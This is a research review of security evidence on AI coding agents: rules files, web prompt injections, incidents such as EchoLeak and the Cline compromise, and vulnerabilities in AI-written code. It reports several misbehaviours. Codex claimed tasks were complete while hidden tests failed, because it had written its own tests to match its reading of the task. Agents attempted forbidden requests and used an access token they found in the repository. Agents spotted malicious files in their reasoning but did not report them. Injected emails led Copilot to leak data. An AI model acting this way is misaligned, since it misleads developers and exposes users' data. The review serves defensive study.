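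These experiments did not involve human programmers, unlike the early user studies. Neil Perry and colleagues found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller effect on security among 58 student programmers working in C, where those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. Both studies used assistants that suggested code, not agents that build whole applications. Developers who add security instructions to a prompt might then review the code less carefully, and none of the newer experiments could detect that effect.

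### Rules files as a security boundary

Developers also use rules files to forbid actions, such as deleting data or using a password the agent finds. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested whether such a file works as a security control, and published the hypotheses and analysis code before the main run. Four agents worked on up to 20 small repositories under three conditions: no rules file, a 278-word rules file, or a neutral file of about the same length. Hidden tests checked whether the code did what each task asked.

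Automated checkers raised 31 flags across the three conditions. Dhuri reviewed each one without knowing which condition it came from and judged them all false alarms, so the experiment found no bugs for the rules file to prevent. The tasks were evidently too easy, or the checkers too narrow, to show whether the file makes code safer. Andročec used different scanners, so the false-alarm rate there may be very different, but nobody has measured it for the 400 applications.

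The file did make one agent, Codex CLI, worse at its tasks. It passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the file, 67.7% with it, and 100% with the neutral file. The cause was a rule about requests that a program may receive twice, such as a payment that a browser resends after losing its connection. The rule required the sender to attach a unique key so that the program could recognise the repeat. Codex applied the rule even where the task had not asked for a key, so the hidden tests for those requests, which sent no key, failed.

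Codex's interpretation was defensible because the rules file also included an instruction to choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous requirement, although another line required agents to implement exactly what the task asked. The other three agents resolved the conflict in favour of the task, and their scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the task was complete while fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests had passed because it had written them to match its interpretation. A developer who relied on that report would not have noticed the problem.

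Dhuri also tested whether three of the agents would get around a refused request, use a destructive shortcut, obey an instruction planted in the project, or install an invented package. For the first three behaviours, Dhuri placed a gate between the agent and a simulated service. The gate was an ordinary program that blocked requests on a fixed list and recorded each attempt.

The agents attempted a forbidden request in five of 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, made all five attempts, and the gate blocked them all. Claude Code and Codex made none in 60 runs. The 45 runs with the neutral file had no gate, and forbidden requests reached the service in seven of them.

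These numbers do not show whether the rules file changed the agents' behaviour. Dhuri had planned to run the first two conditions both with and without the gate, but an error in the run script applied the gate to all of those runs. The study therefore did not measure how often agents would have crossed a boundary with only the file to stop them. The difference between three attempts and two is also much too small to interpret. Even without the error, the 15 runs per condition for each temptation would have fallen short of the minimum of 20 that the registered plan required for a verdict.

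One secondary result suggests that the rules file had some influence. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. The file told it never to use a credential it had not been given for the task. In five runs with the file, no found token reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. Five runs are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits Dhuri's description of the file as advice, which an agent may follow most of the time.

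The gate had a perfect record because Dhuri knew in advance which requests to forbid and put them on the list. A company can do the same for known dangerous commands, but it can't list every harmful action an agent might try. Dhuri also switched off the agents' own permission prompts, so the attempt rates do not apply to the products with those prompts on.

### How many written rules a program could enforce

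Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, examined how many of the security rules developers write for Claude Code could be enforced through its settings. Claude Code reads the rules in a CLAUDE.md file as text, but the program itself enforces its permission and sandbox settings. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and used a model to find security rules and look for a built-in setting that could enforce each one. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

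Under the strictest standard, which requires a setting to cover the whole rule, 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 6.7%). Under looser standards, 14% to 17% did. A rule against running a particular command is easy to enforce because the program can compare each command with a list. The settings cannot enforce a rule against committing secrets because they check commands and file locations, not file contents. A rule that allows a command only during a software release also has no match, because a simple block would stop the command during the release too.

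Some of the more than 95% of rules without a matching setting may still be enforced, because a team can write its own checks or run a secret scanner before accepting code. Yan did not look for such measures. A matching setting also protects no one until a developer switches it on correctly. In Claude Code, for example, a list of allowed internet domains blocks nothing unless the developer also turns on a stricter mode.

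Developers can't tell which rules Claude Code could enforce and which are only advice, because both kinds look the same in the file and the tool doesn't label them. Yan proposes that coding tools show this next to each rule. Even if most rules turned out to be only advice, developers would then know where they need another control.

Many instruction files contain no security rules. Yan cites one study that found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories, and another of 12,110 rules files for the Cursor editor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security. Yan found 870 security rules in 201 of 481 files, or 42%. Yan's broader definition probably accounts for much of the gap, since it includes rules about destructive commands and required approvals. Yan's sample consisted mostly of new and little-known projects, and the method for finding rules missed about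 a third of the rules, so none of these percentages is a reliable estimate for software companies.

The classifier put 538 of the 870 rules, or 62%, in the categories of destructive commands and authorisation. This count is approximate, because the classifier's labels often differed from a human reviewer's. Still, many developers seem to use the file mainly to restrict what the agent does. Such restrictions need enforcement more than a reminder to write parameterised queries does.

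### When the rules file is malicious

*Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* reports a small test of whether malicious rules files, also called memory files, make an agent's code less secure. The researchers gave three combinations of agent and model 36 programming tasks in C and C++ projects, with and without files that encouraged insecure code, and tested whether each completed program contained the relevant flaw.

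The files had no consistent effect. The change in the share of secure programs ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, depending on the agent and the version of the file. The researchers compared 204 pairs of programs, one written with a malicious file and one without. In 15 pairs, only the program written without the file was secure, and in another 15, only the program written with it was. Chance alone could produce this pattern. With one attempt per task, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and other agents or files might give different results.

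The agents differed more in what they told the developer. Claude Code mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode rarely did, even when its reasoning had discussed the file. In 18 sessions, the agent's reasoning described the file as an attack, but the final message named the file in only four of them. Recognising the attack did not reliably lead to secure code either. OWASP advises that a person should approve every change to a rules file, which has the advantage of not depending on the agent to report an attack.

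## Prompt injection attempts and incidents on record

Researchers or paid competitors wrote the attacks in nearly all of the tests so far. Attempts by other people are easiest to find on the public web, because anyone can download pages and search them. A hostile email to a company's assistant leaves no public trace unless the company reports it. The figures for attempts on websites are therefore much better than those for other attempts or for successful attacks of any kind.

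### Instructions to AI systems on public web pages

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, which they compiled partly by swapping synonyms into known examples. After removing quotations and explanations, they had 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 confirmed injections. They used Censys and Shodan only to find more examples, so the Common Crawl figure is the better guide to how common injections are.

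A few authors account for a large share of the injections. One website had 1,262 copies of a single instruction on 359 pages. In the whole collection, 54 basic wordings accounted for 95% of the injections.

The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts (separate sites or servers) |
|---|---:|---:|
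| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

Site operators had placed about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Most of the rest were in material that others had contributed, such as job advertisements, and about 2% were in users' comments. The usual targets were scrapers, programs that copy pages in bulk. All of these texts are meant to divert a model from its task, so they count as attempted prompt injections, but many seem to be site owners' protests or traps rather than attacks on people using an assistant. More harmful aims were rare. Database or system commands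 appeared in 157 injections, and 48 promoted a job candidate, like the hidden line in David C's CV example.

About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, but that is not strong evidence of bad intent. Over half of all the injections were in server headers, information that a server sends with a page but a browser doesn't display. A site owner may put a message there for the innocent reason that it is meant only for machines.

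Many of the injections were fairly old, since 66% of the Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained one.

### Why the count is a lower bound

The search could find only injections that were on archived pages and contained one of the listed phrases, so it missed instructions in images, most instructions in other languages, and any that were worded differently. Common Crawl also lacks most pages that require a login, including much of social media. A hostile site can also show its injection only to AI agents and send the crawler a harmless page.

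The reviewers removed false matches, so most of the remaining error is undercounting. The searched pages contain about 24,000 injections if the phrases catch half of them, and about 1.2 million if they catch one in a hundred. Khodayari and colleagues do not estimate how many the phrases missed.

The injections missing from the count may also be the more dangerous ones, because filters look for the same well-known phrases and careful attackers have a reason to avoid them. The total is a lower bound on injections of all kinds, but not on malicious ones, because it includes many jokes and protests.

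### How often models obeyed

The compliance experiment used 100 different injections from the collection. Khodayari and colleagues gave each of 13 models the page containing each injection, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small open models did so in 4.2% of their trials, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized and proprietary models in 0.6%.

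The highest rate, 8% (24 of 300 trials), was for small models reading plain text. Plain text lacks the markup that shows which parts of a page are hidden, so an injection looks like any other sentence. This rate could be too low. Converting a page to plain text normally removes headers and code comments, so in some trials the model may never have seen the injection.

The low rates for the other formats are partly due to models failing to finish. With the full server response, models followed the injected instructions in only 0.2% of trials, but 25.8% of trials ended in an error, mostly because the input was too long. In six trials, the model flagged the injection but still followed it.

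These injections are more like what a browsing assistant would ordinarily encounter than the attacks in most benchmarks are. But the experiment compared models and page formats, not defences. The models also had no tools, and a model that switches to German when a page tells it to might still refuse to make a payment.

### What security teams have found

Google also searched Common Crawl for prompt injections, as Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande report in *AI threats in the wild*, an April 2026 post. The team matched known phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Many of the injections were harmless pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others were meant to get a business recommended or to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Some site owners wanted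 summaries of their pages to include useful context.

Google found a small number of attempts to steal data and several that tried to delete the user's files. Most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little sign of the advanced techniques that others had published in 2025.

Detections of malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. More people may be attempting injections, a few sites may have copied an instruction onto many pages, or the archive may have changed which pages it collected.

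Other security companies describe the threat in stronger terms. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes 12 cases and concludes that attackers were actively using indirect injection. It rates each case by the harm it would cause if a model obeyed. Data destruction, which it rates as critical, made up 14.2% of Unit 42's detections, but this category includes a one-line request to delete a database, and Google considered a similarly simple instruction unlikely to work.

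Unit 42's most convincing example is a web page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page was clearly an attempt at fraud, and it contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. However, Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, an April 2026 report for the security company Forcepoint, Sewani calls each of ten web pages an "incident". The report shows the instructions on the pages, but no case of an AI system following them. One page had instructions to pay $5,000, and another had instructions to write a poem about corn. A third had instructions not to reveal a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a security puzzle, so that page may have been part of a game. The site with the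 $5,000 instructions is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the reports' totals would count some attempts twice.

Sewani suspected organised tooling because several sites used the same wording. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition but did not take it as proof of coordination. Repeated wording can also come from people copying jokes or attacks from one another. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

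Two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler look more deliberate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find them. A prankster would have little reason to do this. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Each campaign still counts only as an attempt until an agent follows the injected instructions.

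### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential information by sending the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow instructions in it and send internal data to the outsider's server without the employee clicking on anything.

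*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains which protections failed. Microsoft's injection filter missed the email because it read like a normal business request. Another control removed outside links from Copilot's answers but did not recognise every way of writing a link. The chat window also loaded images automatically. A browser rule should have blocked requests to unknown sites, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft service that could forward them.

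The underlying problem was that Copilot handled a stranger's email together with the company's internal files. Under the rule of thumb that David C passed on, Copilot would have had no access to internal files while it processed the email. But employees could not then have used it to compare a customer's message with internal documents.

Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak, a serious vulnerability, on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. The details became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. The attack had been shown to work, but they report that Microsoft had no evidence of anyone using it against customers.

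The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because victims would have had little reason to complain. The attacker could instruct Copilot not to mention the email, and the most suspicious thing the user would have seen was a broken image. Finding victims would have depended mainly on records held by Microsoft and its customers.

### Two cases at Amazon

AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) is a response to a researcher's published demonstrations of attacks on two of the company's coding assistants. The attacks worked only if a developer had a chat open and let the assistant read a malicious file. The assistant could then run certain commands, including ones for searching files, without the developer's approval.

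Amazon's update added the missing control, human confirmation. The affected commands now need the developer's explicit agreement before they run, according to OffSeq (2025), which reproduces the bulletin. How much this helps depends on whether developers read the requests, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives reason to doubt that they do.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, a real attacker obtained an access token for the public code repository of Amazon Q's extension for the Visual Studio Code editor and used it to add malicious code. Amazon's release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0, which went out to customers. AWS (2025) found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. Amazon replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

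SC Media reported that the attacker told the news site 404 Media the code was a deliberately defective "wiper" (a program that erases data) meant to expose Amazon's poor security. It also reported that Amazon at first said only that someone had "attempted" an unapproved change. Amazon confirmed in the later bulletin that the change had reached customers.

The main failures were a token with too much access and a release process that let the change through. Both are familiar problems in ordinary software. The attacker did not need to deceive a model to get in, so the case is better evidence about the security of software releases than about prompt injection.

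### The altered Cline package

Prompt injection probably led to an incident at Cline, the maker of an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an AI agent to sort new bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent that read it could run commands.

The agent had few permissions, but it shared a cache of reusable files with the process that published nightly versions of Cline. Someone who hijacked the agent could tamper with those files and, when the publishing process used them, steal the keys Cline used to release its software.

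The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this vulnerability privately to Cline on 1 January, followed up three times without a useful reply, and published it in *Clinejection* (2026) on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February, someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent they had not asked for. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the rest of the package was unchanged, no malicious code reached users, and nobody accessed their data. The versions for code editors were unaffected.

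LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of an unwanted program with extensive access to the computer. The number of people affected may be lower, because automated systems also download packages and one person can download the same package several times. Cline called the effect on users low, but the downloads still count as an incident, and the same key would have let an attacker distribute something much worse.

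The evidence that the key was obtained through prompt injection is strong but circumstantial. Khan noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February, before the vulnerability was public. On 10 February, an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working keys. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to an injection in the title of a bug report. Khan was more cautious, writing that the publisher had "presumably" exploited the same flaw.

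Least privilege would have helped most, since an agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need to run commands. Better isolation would have kept the agent away from files that the publishing process later trusted. According to Khan, the security company Aikido had publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration. Part of the failure had nothing to do with AI. If Cline had answered the first report, or deleted the right key in February, nobody could have used that key on 17 February.

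Cline said that any future automation of this kind would have read access but be unable to run commands. It stopped using shared caches in processes that handle publishing keys, and replaced long-lived npm keys with a system that ties each release to a particular build. Staff who retire a key now have to check that the key itself no longer works. In February they relied on a management page that showed no active keys because it did not list the exposed one.

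### What the official records contain

The public records of these cases do not show clearly what happened to users. The table compares the three cases with available severity ratings.

| Case | How the record describes it | Severity | Known effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Injection, in a general category | 9.3, critical | None |
| Altered Amazon Q extension | Embedded malicious code | 5.1, medium | Code arrived but failed to run |
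| Altered Cline package | Unauthorised publication | Low | Unwanted program installed |

The severity ratings of these three cases are in the opposite order to their known effects, so ranking the cases by severity would misrepresent the harm done. The ratings are not necessarily wrong, because a severity rating mostly describes what a flaw could allow, not what anyone has done with it. The first two scores also use different versions of the scoring system. Experts can disagree even about the same flaw, as when Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

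The descriptions can also hide the role of prompt injection. The record reproduced by GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists EchoLeak as "Ai command injection", so a search for "prompt injection" would miss it. RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* (2025) reproduces the Amazon extension's category, embedded malicious code, which doesn't distinguish code that erases files itself from code that orders an assistant to do so. For Cline, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* reports that the low rating and the bland phrase "unauthorized npm publish" made its author suspicious enough to investigate.

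Records can go out of date as well. EchoLeak's entry lists exploitation as "none", but the US cybersecurity agency CISA made that assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after publication. In November 2026 the entry also showed an automated estimate of a roughly 7% chance of exploitation in the following month, although Microsoft had completed its fix 18 months earlier. Such estimates make more sense for software that customers have to update themselves.

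Vulnerability records rarely cover assistants that companies build for their own staff, because no outside customers need a warning. The records also do not include the number of attempts or victims.

AI incident databases record events rather than flaws, so they can include harm that has no product number or patch. AIAAIC, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor all rely largely on news coverage, so they are likely to miss events that nobody noticed or wanted to publicise, such as a doctored CV that worked.

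Press coverage can also lead databases to include incidents that did not happen. EchoLeak was a demonstration, but it received wide attention as a "real-world" attack, and a database editor working from headlines could easily record it as an incident.

Outsiders could trace the Cline attack because the bug reports and release logs were public. At a bank or hospital, the same evidence would be in private logs, and the public might learn only that data had leaked. Even detailed vulnerability records have no standard field listing the recommended controls that were in place at the time. Researchers comparing protected and unprotected systems have to reconstruct that information case by case, and usually only the affected company has it.

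## Vulnerabilities in real software written with AI

Vulnerability records also rarely show whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code. Researchers studying how secure AI-written code is in practice have to identify it themselves, mostly in public GitHub projects, and their results depend heavily on how they identify it.

### How researchers identify AI-written code

Some developers note in a comment that an AI tool such as ChatGPT wrote a function. These comments are easy to search for, but many developers never leave them, and someone may have since rewritten the function.

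Commit metadata reveals more about which changes involved AI. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, recorded with an author and a message. Some coding agents commit under their own account, and others name themselves as co-author in the message. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent or Human?* that these labels depend on settings. Claude Code users can replace the label with any text, Cursor users can switch it off, and the default for Copilot in Visual Studio Code changed in three consecutive releases. A jump in labelled commits may therefore come from a software update.

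Labels can also disappear when a project's maintainers merge a pull request (a proposed change), because they often combine all its commits into one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories and found only 843 commits labelled as the work of OpenAI's Codex, while another dataset contained 814,522 Codex pull requests. Claude Code had the opposite pattern, with 850,157 commits and 5,137 pull requests. Searching only for Claude Code's own account would have found 3.3% of its labelled commits.

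False matches also occur, though less often. Segal, Segal and colleagues (*Agents on the Patch Path*, 2026) discarded 29 of 498 security advisories because their search for the agent Devin had found two people called Devin.

Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels from commits and tested whether trained detectors could still identify those made by AI agents. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best detector rated the agent's as more likely to be an agent's about 86% of the time. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, and at that share at most a third of the commits a detector flagged came from agents. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since some of the "human" commits could be unlabelled agent work. The detectors relied mostly on the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's messages had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people, so a developer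 who writes long messages may be mistaken for an agent.

The classifier in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) scored 97.2% on a combined measure of precision and recall when telling five agents apart. That task is easier than telling an agent from a person, so the score does not show that the classifier can find unlabelled AI code.

### Files that credit an AI tool

In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) analysed 7,703 files with comments crediting one of four AI tools. The scanner CodeQL found no recognised type of weakness in 87.9% of them. It flagged 16% to 19% of the Python files, compared with about 9% of the JavaScript files.

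Schreiber and Tippe published their paper in October 2025 but collected the code in February 2024, and about 92% of it credited ChatGPT. The results therefore mostly describe code that people copied from an early chatbot, before agents that edit whole projects became common. Schreiber and Tippe also treated everything from the comment crediting the AI tool onwards as AI-written, which may include code that people added later. Without a matched set of human-written files, it is impossible to tell whether 12% of files having findings is high or low.

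### *AI Code in the Wild*

In the most ambitious of these studies, *AI Code in the Wild* (December 2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues used a trained detector. They examined changes made to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories from 2022 to mid-2025. They also collected more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities, each with the vulnerable code and its fix.

The detector attributed to AI an unusually large share of two types of weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software flaws. It attributed to AI 50.7% of cases of CWE-1236, in which a program exports a spreadsheet file without neutralising text that the spreadsheet will run as a formula. It also attributed to AI 43.1% of cases of CWE-916, in which a program stores passwords using a method that is too quick to compute, so an attacker can guess them faster. Wang and colleagues conclude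 that AI tends to repeat a few insecure patterns.

The detector's error rate makes these shares hard to interpret. In a test with equal numbers of AI and human files, 71.6% of the files it flagged were AI-written, and it flagged 72.2% of all the AI-written files. It must therefore have wrongly flagged

0.722 × (1 − 0.716) ÷ 0.716 ≈ 0.286,

or about 29% of the human files. At that rate, the detector would report a 29% AI share in a collection with no AI code at all. The shares that Wang and colleagues report for individual languages range from 25% for Java to 45% for TypeScript, so false alarms alone could produce the lowest ones. They also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

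The detector may do even worse on current code. All the human-written files in the test dated from 2008 to 2010, so it may partly have learned to tell old code from new. The shares for the two weaknesses are well above 29%, which suggests a real effect, but false alarms may also be more common for routine tasks such as exporting a spreadsheet or hashing a password, where even human-written code may look machine-written.

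The paper is also inconsistent about whether AI does more to introduce vulnerabilities or to fix them. In one analysis, AI's share of the vulnerable code exceeds its share of the fixes in every language. In another, its share of the fixes is the larger of the two throughout 2022 and for most of 2023.

### Human review

Wang and colleagues describe people as "security gatekeepers" and write that flaws introduced by AI last longer when review is shallow. This is plausible, but they report no measure of how carefully anyone reviewed the code or how long the flaws lasted. Studies of pull requests provide more direct evidence because pull requests record whether the code was merged.

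Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, selected 675 security-related pull requests from 33,596 that agents had submitted to fairly popular projects by August 2025. They ran the scanner Semgrep on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the change added at least one scanner finding. The totals below combine the paper's figures for each agent.

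| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new scanner finding | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Merged | 354 | 51 | 14% |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 | 13% |
| Still open | 102 | 24 | 24% |

Maintainers merged changes with new findings about as readily as those without. Many rejections had other causes, such as inactivity or missing tests. However, nobody confirmed that the findings were exploitable, so maintainers may have been right to ignore some of them.

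A few pull requests also dominate the paper's list of common weaknesses. More than a third of all findings (306) concerned text-matching patterns that can become extremely slow on certain inputs. Of these, 289 came from rejected Copilot pull requests, only 15 of which had any findings.

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) found that about 70% of AI agents' pull requests to popular Python projects had no comments. Of the 4,762 uncommented pull requests it examined, all of which maintainers had merged or closed, 98.5% did not change the total number of Semgrep findings. Maintainers may read a change without commenting on it, so a lack of comments does not prove that nobody reviewed it. An unchanged total can also mean that a pull request fixed one finding and introduced another. Codex submitted 4,557 of the 4,762, so the result is weak evidence about other agents.

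Neither study compared the agents' pull requests with similar ones from people, so they can't show whether agents add more flaws than human contributors do.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

*Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, counts published vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. Its published method has four main steps.

1. The software collects advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
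2. It uses `git blame`, a tool that shows which commit last changed each line, to trace the faulty lines back to the commits that introduced them.
3. It checks those commits for the labels of 40 AI coding tools.
4. A language model studies each labelled commit and decides whether it actually caused the vulnerability.

Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, the Radar linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools and rated 43 of them high or critical. The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

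The Radar scanned 46,831 advisories but could trace a fix for only 24% of them, and it could find AI labels only in that group. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the traceable advisories, compared with 0.2% of all those scanned. AI's true share is probably higher, since the Radar cannot detect unlabelled AI code. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register that the agent OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be largely AI-written, but that the team could confirm only about 20 cases. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao estimates that the real total is five to ten times the detected one, or roughly 3% to 7% of the traceable advisories. This estimate is rough because projects like OpenClaw may have lost more of their labels than most.

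The method can also wrongly attribute a flaw to AI. The last commit to change a line may only have moved or reformatted it, and if the flaw is a missing check, there is no faulty line to trace. A co-author label shows that a tool took part in the commit, but not that it wrote the lines in question. The language model is meant to remove such cases. Georgia Tech SSLab puts the precision of an initial screening at about 80%, and a more thorough automated investigation follows.

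Segal and colleagues made a similar-looking count, but they searched for AI labels on the commits that advisories cite, which are usually the fixes. The share of reviewed GitHub advisories with such evidence rose from 0.05% in 2024 to 1.0% in 2025 and 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. This shows that agents increasingly help to repair vulnerabilities, but not who introduced them.

### Why a rising count is ambiguous

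Vulnerability counts, which cover all software and not only code written with AI, are rising. The US National Vulnerability Database added 45,207 entries in 2026 by 27 July, close to the total for all of 2025, according to The Next Web. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high and critical vulnerabilities from notable organisations in June and 2,500 in July, several times the monthly record before AI models became much better at finding flaws. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the growth to closer examination of previously ignored software.

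Some entries describe flaws that do not exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog found AI had invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities reported from a single GitHub repository. Invented flaws are less of a problem for the Radar, which relies on tracing real fixes.

A rise in AI-linked vulnerabilities could therefore mean that developers use more AI, that tools label more of their work, that people find more of the flaws, or that AI-written code has become less secure. The invented numbers below show how to separate these explanations. In each of the last four scenarios, one of these factors doubles and the count of AI-linked vulnerabilities rises from 20 to 40.

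| Invented scenario | AI-written changes | Share labelled | AI-linked flaws counted | Flaws per 1,000 labelled AI changes | Flaws per 1,000 human changes | AI rate ÷ human rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting year | 100,000 | 10% | 20 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| More AI-written code | 200,000 | 10% | 40 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Better labelling | 100,000 | 20% | 40 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Worse AI-written code | 100,000 | 10% | 40 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
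| Better bug-finding | 100,000 | 10% | 40 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Dividing the number of flaws by the number of labelled AI changes rules out more code and better labelling as explanations, because both increase the two numbers by the same proportion. To distinguish worse code from better bug-finding, researchers also need the flaw rate for human-written code in the same projects, because only worse AI-written code changes the ratio between the two rates. To distinguish more code from better labelling, they would need a measure of AI use that does not depend on labels, such as the tool companies' usage records.

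The table assumes that researchers know which changes people made. In practice they would probably count unlabelled AI changes as human, which would make the difference look smaller. Suppose the scenario with worse AI code also includes 100,000 human changes. Adding the 90,000 unlabelled AI changes to them raises the apparent human rate from 2 to about 2.9 per 1,000, so the ratio of the AI rate to the human rate falls from 2 to about 1.4.

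The flaws and the changes also have to come from the same code. Wang and colleagues' detector attributed less than a quarter of the vulnerable code to AI, a smaller share than it found among all files in any one language. This does not show that AI-written code is safer, because the vulnerable code came from different projects and much of it may have been written before AI tools were common. A fair comparison would follow AI and human changes made in the same month for the same length of time.

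The available figures are not enough to do this for the Radar's count. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with any labelled AI commits, these commits rose from 1.6% to 6.7% of activity between December 2025 and March 2026. This growth could account for much of the almost sixfold rise in the Radar's count between January and March. However, the two sources cover different projects, and the code behind a vulnerability published in March may be months or years old.

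Khosravani and Mockus calculated something close to the ratio in the last column, but for ordinary bugs. They took bugs that people had fixed and checked whether AI had made the previous change to the same file. Claude Code had made that change 0.33 times as often as its share of commits would predict, and two other agents 0.38 and 0.56 times as often. These results are evidence against AI code being generally more defective, but they may be too favourable because the calculation leaves out bugs that an agent fixed, and developers who write code with an agent may well use it to fix that code too. The results also cover bugs in general, most of which are not vulnerabilities.

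Researchers who audit a fixed set of applications don't have to rely on what others happen to report. Deng and colleagues found vulnerabilities in real AI-written applications this way, and used some of them in their experiment on prompts. If researchers also audited a comparable set of human-written applications, they could directly measure the vulnerability rates of both.

### Exploitation and security guidance

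None of these datasets records how many of the flaws attackers exploited. The Radar's entries give the severity, the AI tool, the programming language and a description. In a Georgia Tech article, Zhao says the vulnerabilities the team found "lead to breaches", but the Radar does not list any breaches. Matching its entries against the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities would give a minimum count of those exploited.

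The closest figures are for flaws that AI found or helped to fix, not flaws it introduced. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities (1.3%) that people discovered with AI's help in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Segal and colleagues give automated estimates of the chance of exploitation for 369 advisories with evidence that AI helped with the fix. The median estimate was 0.35%, almost the same as for other advisories from the same months, and only two were above 10%.

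The datasets also do not record whether developers followed security guidance. Segal and colleagues come closest, because they searched for rules files, but they did not read the files, and they linked a file to an advisory only if the cited commit had added it. The presence of a file would also be a poor measure of whether developers followed security guidance, since Yan found that many rules files contain no security rules.

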